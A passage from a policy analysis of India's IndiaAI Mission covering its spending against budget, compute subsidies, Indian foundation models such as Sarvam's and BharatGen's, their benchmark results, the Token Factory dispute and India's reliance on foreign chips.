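| Actual spending | 19.24 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) | not yet published |

By the end of 2025, more than a third of the way through its five years, the mission had spent ₹276.10 crore, or 2.7% of its outlay. Niranjana S. Menon (2026) says in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* that the mission has used less than half of its allocations since launch. That figure is generous, because it counts the whole revised estimate of ₹800 crore for 2025–26 as spent. By December, the mission had spent 13% of that year's original budget.

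These figures seem to conflict with the much larger subsidy totals. In early 2026, the Takshashila Institution wrote that the mission had "disbursed" over ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies, about four times what all seven pillars together had spent by December. The mission could not have paid out that much. It had received only ₹400.94 crore from the government by 9 February 2026, according to a parliamentary reply cited by veda.ng.

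The discrepancy arises because the portal's total is "subsidy allocated", meaning money the mission has promised to approved projects. The mission owes a supplier only for the hours a project runs, so payments can come months after approval, and some of the promised money may never be spent. The allocated total rose from ₹439.63 crore in November 2025 to ₹1,325.87 crore by May 2026, which is more than the mission's entire budget for 2026–27. If model builders use most of their hours this year, MeitY will need a higher revised estimate or will have to spend less on the mission's other pillars.

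In March 2026, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology criticised MeitY because the mission had spent only 32% of its revised estimate with three months of the year left, and asked the ministry to explain the low spending. The committee also called MeitY's failure to persuade the finance ministry to provide the money it requested "a matter of concern". Members asked why the 10,000 GPUs promised in 2024 were late, even though MeitY had by then onboarded more than 38,000.

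MeitY replied that setting up the mission had taken time, that the AI Impact Summit had affected when money was spent, and that it had already met many of its targets for 2025–26. It told the committee that the finance ministry bases allocations partly on past spending, and that MeitY would ask for more money later in the year. *Finance ministry cuts MeitY allocation by 17% for FY27 amid underspending* (Das, 2026) also links the halving of the mission's budget to its low spending. The schemes that MeitY told the committee it was prioritising in 2026–27 included semiconductors, electronic components and cyber security, but not the mission.

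Low spending is only partly a sign of failure, because the government has not had to pay for idle GPUs so far. Weak demand therefore leaves money unspent rather than wasted. But the other pillars do not depend on GPU use, and the government has not published spending by pillar, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from computing.

### Whether the money should go to data instead

Critics of the mission's priorities point out that it set aside about 23 times as much for computing as for its datasets platform. Subbarao told Akshita Singh that "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus" in Indian languages. Kanishk Agrawal, chief technology officer of the IT company Judge Group India, also considered getting good data and experienced staff a bigger long-term problem than getting hardware.

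Falling prices strengthen this objection. The L1 rate for an H100 fell 18%, from ₹170 in January 2025 to around ₹140 by October 2026, so the mission could have bought more GPU-hours for the same money by waiting. Data can also be reused, unlike a GPU-hour, and a good collection of Konkani speech can help train every later model. On this view, the government should pay for the data first and rent the chips when they are cheaper.

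The argument for subsidising computing now rather than waiting is that developers learn to train large models by doing it, and a team that cannot afford GPUs today may adapt a foreign model or move abroad. Subbarao himself said the programme's prices had given researchers a workable alternative to clouds that charge in dollars. Because the mission pays by the hour, it benefits when L1 rates fall, although the five-year purchases planned in October 2026 could remove that advantage.

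The ratio of 23 to 1 also exaggerates the imbalance. Computing is expensive, so equal spending would not be a sensible target, and the mission also pays for data outside the datasets platform. The targets MeitY gave the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology for its foundation-model work in 2025–26 included gathering and labelling data in 12 languages. The mission had spent less than 3% of its outlay by December 2025, so it could have paid for far more data in its first two years without taking money from computing.

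## Foundation models and the aim of sovereignty

Most of the computing subsidy goes to companies and institutes that build Indian foundation models, and officials justify this spending on grounds of sovereignty. In 2024 the Cabinet promised "the tech sovereignty of India" without defining it. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) refers to "strategic autonomy" and to AI "rooted in local languages, datasets, and regulatory frameworks". When Vaishnaw invited proposals for models in January 2025, he stressed access instead, saying that Prime Minister Modi believed in "making modern technology accessible to everyone".

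Sovereignty can mean at least four things, and each protects India against a different risk.

| Meaning | Risk it reduces | Does the mission address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models built in India | Foreign developers withdraw their models or neglect Indian languages | Yes, through grants and subsidised GPUs |
| Data and servers kept in India | Sensitive data leaves the country | Partly, by renting from companies in India, some of which resell foreign clouds |
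| Secure access to chips | Export controls or shortages cut off supplies | Partly, by subsidising GPUs and planning a national cluster of 3,000 |
| Chips designed or made in India | India depends on foreign chip companies | No, this belongs to the India Semiconductor Mission |

The semiconductor programme has an outlay of ₹76,000 crore, about seven times the IndiaAI Mission's. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) describes the planned cluster as a secure facility for "sovereign and strategic" applications.

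### How model builders get support

The call for models came on 30 January 2025, alongside the first GPU prices. It was open to start-ups, researchers and entrepreneurs, who had to train their models on Indian datasets. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) lists the criteria, including the team's experience, the technical plan, the model's usefulness and the budget. Successful applicants could receive grants and computing credits as they reached agreed milestones. The government could also invest in return for equity, and applicants could raise money elsewhere.

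The government received more than 500 proposals. It chose 12 organisations in the first two phases, according to PIB. They included Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani.ai, Gan AI, Avataar AI, the research lab of the IT company Tech Mahindra, and BharatGen, a project led by IIT Bombay. By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and eight for small language models. Prasada told Parliament that applicants keep the intellectual property.

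Accounts differ on how much of the computing bill the mission pays. Outlook Business reported a full subsidy for foundation models, but *India AI Stack* puts the share at "up to 25%", through grants and equity, and Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar has mentioned a 40% discount. Judging by the sums for Sarvam, the 100% and 40% figures could both be right.

### Sarvam's GPUs and the government's stake

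Kumar and Vivek Raghavan founded Sarvam in Bengaluru in 2023, and it was the first start-up to receive the mission's support, according to Business Today (2026). Yotta supplied it with 4,096 H100s. Outlook Business reported that ₹98.68 crore (88%) of the first ₹111.85 crore in GPU subsidies was for Sarvam.

That subsidy is 40% of the project's reported cost of ₹246.71 crore, which is close to the cost of the GPUs alone. In the first round of bidding, the L1 rate for an H100 reserved for six months was ₹139 an hour. At that rate, 4,096 of them cost about ₹246 crore for 180 days. The Press Information Bureau later put Sarvam's total "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore, so the mission seems to have covered the whole computing bill, 40% through the ordinary subsidy and the other ₹148 crore in another form.

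In return for some or all of this support, Sarvam issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debts that must turn into shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The government expected to own 1–2% of the company after a $300 million funding round that valued it at about $1.5 billion. If the debentures convert at that valuation and ₹87 to the dollar, ₹148 crore would buy 1.1% of Sarvam and the full ₹246.72 crore would buy 1.9%, both within the reported range.

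Such a stake would give taxpayers a share of any gains but probably little influence over the company. The conversion was still pending on 25 June 2026, when Sarvam had raised $234 million of the $300 million. It is unclear whether the conversion has since gone ahead.

### The models and their test results

Sarvam AI announced its 30-billion and 105-billion parameter models at the February 2026 summit and released them the next month under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. The company says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it trained both from scratch in India, using datasets its own staff had prepared. It had built its earlier model, Sarvam M, by adapting one from the French company Mistral.

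Both new models use a mixture-of-experts design, which reduces the computation needed to run them by activating only some of the parameters for each token (a short piece of text). The larger model activates about 10 billion of its 106 billion parameters. Sarvam trained it on 12 trillion tokens and the smaller model on 16 trillion, including text in ten major Indian languages, according to daily.dev's summary of the release. Open Source For You (2026) reported that the larger model can process 128,000 tokens at once and the smaller one 32,000.

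Sarvam compared its larger model with DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both then about a year old. Artificial Analysis published the first independent results on 2 April 2026. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model 18 points and the smaller one 12 on an index that combines several tests. Sarvam M had earlier scored 8 on the same index.

Those tests mostly measure general ability, but the mission's case for Indian models rests on Indian languages. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), published in October, compared the quality of models' answers in those languages. The table gives some of its scores; higher is better.

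| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 3.96 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Google | 3.93 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta | 3.84 |
| Sarvam 105B (version 1026) | Sarvam AI | 3.34 |
| Sarvam 30B | Sarvam AI | 2.51 |
| Qwen3 30B | Alibaba | 2.49 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B | Nvidia | 2.43 |
| Evon 3.3 30B | Gnani.ai | 1.87 |

Sarvam's larger model beat several foreign models but trailed two of Google's Gemma models with less than a third of its parameters. Its lower running cost does not make up for this, because the smaller Gemma activates only about 4 billion parameters per token. The study may not be fully independent, because its tests use Nvidia's software and Nvidia gave Sarvam technical help. However, Nvidia's own models did worse than Sarvam's larger one.

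*IndicDBBench* (2026), a more specialised test, measures how well models turn questions into working database queries. Sarvam 105B succeeded on 20% of the tasks in English and on 11% to 15% in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. Its average for the five Indian languages was 7 percentage points below its English score, compared with gaps of 18.6 points for Google's older Gemma 3 27B and 6.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Sarvam's gap looks small partly because its English score was low, and in relative terms its accuracy fell by about 35%.

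BharatGen has received a larger commitment than Sarvam. Kanchwala reports in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board* that the mission allocated it ₹988.6 crore, though she notes that another report gives a higher figure. Its Param2 model, which BharatGen says it built from scratch, has 17 billion parameters and covers 22 Indian languages and English. BharatGen has also released models for recognising and producing speech and for reading Indian documents.

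There appears to be no fully independent test of Param2. IndicParam, a test in 11 Indian languages and a mixture of Sanskrit and English, includes results for Sarvam 30B and a BharatGen model named PARAM-2. But *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that some of IndicParam's authors work with BharatGen. The survey also found that the main Indian developers have not adopted a common test for Indian languages, which makes their own claims hard to compare.

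Prasada's August 2026 list of released models also included Gnani.ai's speech-to-speech model and Avataar's video generator. Neither appears to have been independently tested. The Evon score in the table is for a separate text model from Gnani.ai.

### Chinese models on Indian servers

In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that lets businesses pay to use AI models running on GPUs in India. The catalogue includes Sarvam 105B, Google's Gemma 4 and models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (Business Standard, *Explained*, 2026). The launch drew an online backlash because Sarvam was a leading advocate of Indian AI independence, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026).

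According to Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026), Kumar replied that Token Factory ran on privately bought GPUs and that Sarvam had used the subsidised ones to train its 105-billion parameter model. He also said the subsidy had gone to cloud providers rather than to Sarvam. Who received the money matters little, because Sarvam still got computing time it would otherwise have had to buy. It matters more whether Token Factory used any of that time.

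Krishnan said the government saw no misuse, "based on what Sarvam has told us", according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). That wording suggests the ministry relied at least partly on the company's account. Krishnan also said that AI companies need revenue and that the mission was still supporting Sarvam as it worked towards a trillion-parameter model.

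The dispute arose because sovereignty can mean keeping data in India or building models there. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so an Indian company can run a Chinese one on its own servers and keep customers' data in India. Krishnan said government departments also use open-weight models for this reason. Someone who wants data kept in India can therefore approve of Token Factory, while someone who wants India to build its own models may see it as a retreat.

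### Dependence on foreign chips

Even the models built in India rely heavily on foreign technology. Sarvam trained its models on Nvidia H100 chips linked by Nvidia's networking equipment, according to an Nvidia case study. It also used Nvidia's NeMo and Megatron-LM software for the initial training and another Nvidia tool for later stages, according to Nvidia engineers. The Press Information Bureau describes Sarvam's platform as having "everything developed, deployed, and governed entirely in India", which is not true of the chips or much of the training software.

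India imports almost all its GPUs, and even its public supercomputers mostly run on proprietary hardware and software, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. A foreign government could therefore restrict sales, or a supplier could change its products in ways that hurt India. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India, but withdrew them that May.

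New export controls would make it harder for India to add or replace GPUs, but those already in the country would keep working, so Indian developers would fall behind gradually. A foreign company, however, can immediately cut off access to a model on its own servers. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (2026) linked renewed interest in sovereign AI to restrictions on access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that June. Indian models offer real protection against losing access in this way, even when they run on imported chips.

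The programme offers chips from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia, which gives users some protection if Nvidia raises its prices or runs short. But all five companies are American, so the variety offers little protection against US export controls. Nvidia also made most of the chips offered in the first round, and developers who switch to another maker may have to adapt software they wrote for Nvidia's chips.

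Another reply is that India can have useful control without making every component. The Centre for Society and Policy points to the European Union, which combines investment in domestic capacity with rules on data location and supply chains, and to Singapore, which emphasises certifying the security of cloud services. It recommends agreements with other governments to make chip supplies more predictable. Amazon Web Services, which has a commercial interest in India staying open to foreign clouds, supported the centre's research. Still, such agreements could help sooner than an Indian chip industry could.

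India also plans to make its own AI chips, but the plan is at an early stage. *India AI Stack* mentions custom AI chips under development without naming a design, a manufacturer or a delivery date. It also cites SHAKTI and VEGA, two families of Indian-designed chips, but these are general-purpose processors rather than GPUs. By August 2026, the semiconductor programme had approved 12 manufacturing projects, three of which had begun commercial production, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. Even with factories, India would still need a competitive GPU design. An interviewee in Business Today's March 2026 cover story said India was "not in that race today" and would have to import chips for perhaps five years.

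### A few model builders or broad access

Model builders have received more than 85% of the computing subsidy, although the Press Information Bureau says AI "should not remain limited to a few companies, institutions, or countries". Sarvam received roughly 450 times as many GPU-hours as the average ordinary project. BharatGen's ₹988.6 crore equals about half the Innovation Centre's budget, but some of the money may come from the compute pillar.

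The Ken's *Make India Competitive Again* complained early on that there was "one anointed winner while many others are left confused". It also asked whether Sarvam's funding from investors such as Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures was compatible with a sovereign model. The government has since chosen more builders, which weakens the first complaint. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's broader criticism, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, still applies. They argue that India should judge its policy by the depth of the industry it creates, including companies that run models and build applications, rather than by the number of companies it selects or GPUs it allocates.

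The argument for concentrating the subsidy is that training large models requires many GPUs. The Centre for Society and Policy says a single training run for one of the most advanced models can take 10,000 to 20,000, and it criticises India for spreading its capacity too thinly. By that standard, even Sarvam's allocation was small. Dividing it among hundreds of start-ups would have left none of them able to train a comparable model in the same time.

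Much of the capacity was idle in early 2026, so model builders have probably not kept many smaller users from getting GPUs. But they compete with other users for subsidy money, and this will matter more if demand grows faster than the mission's yearly budget.

Builders can also share the benefits by releasing their models. Any Indian start-up can use Sarvam's models without applying to a committee. But builders own the intellectual property and may keep later models closed. Start-ups can also download Gemma 4, which scored higher in Indian languages, so free access to Sarvam's models will be more useful if their quality catches up.
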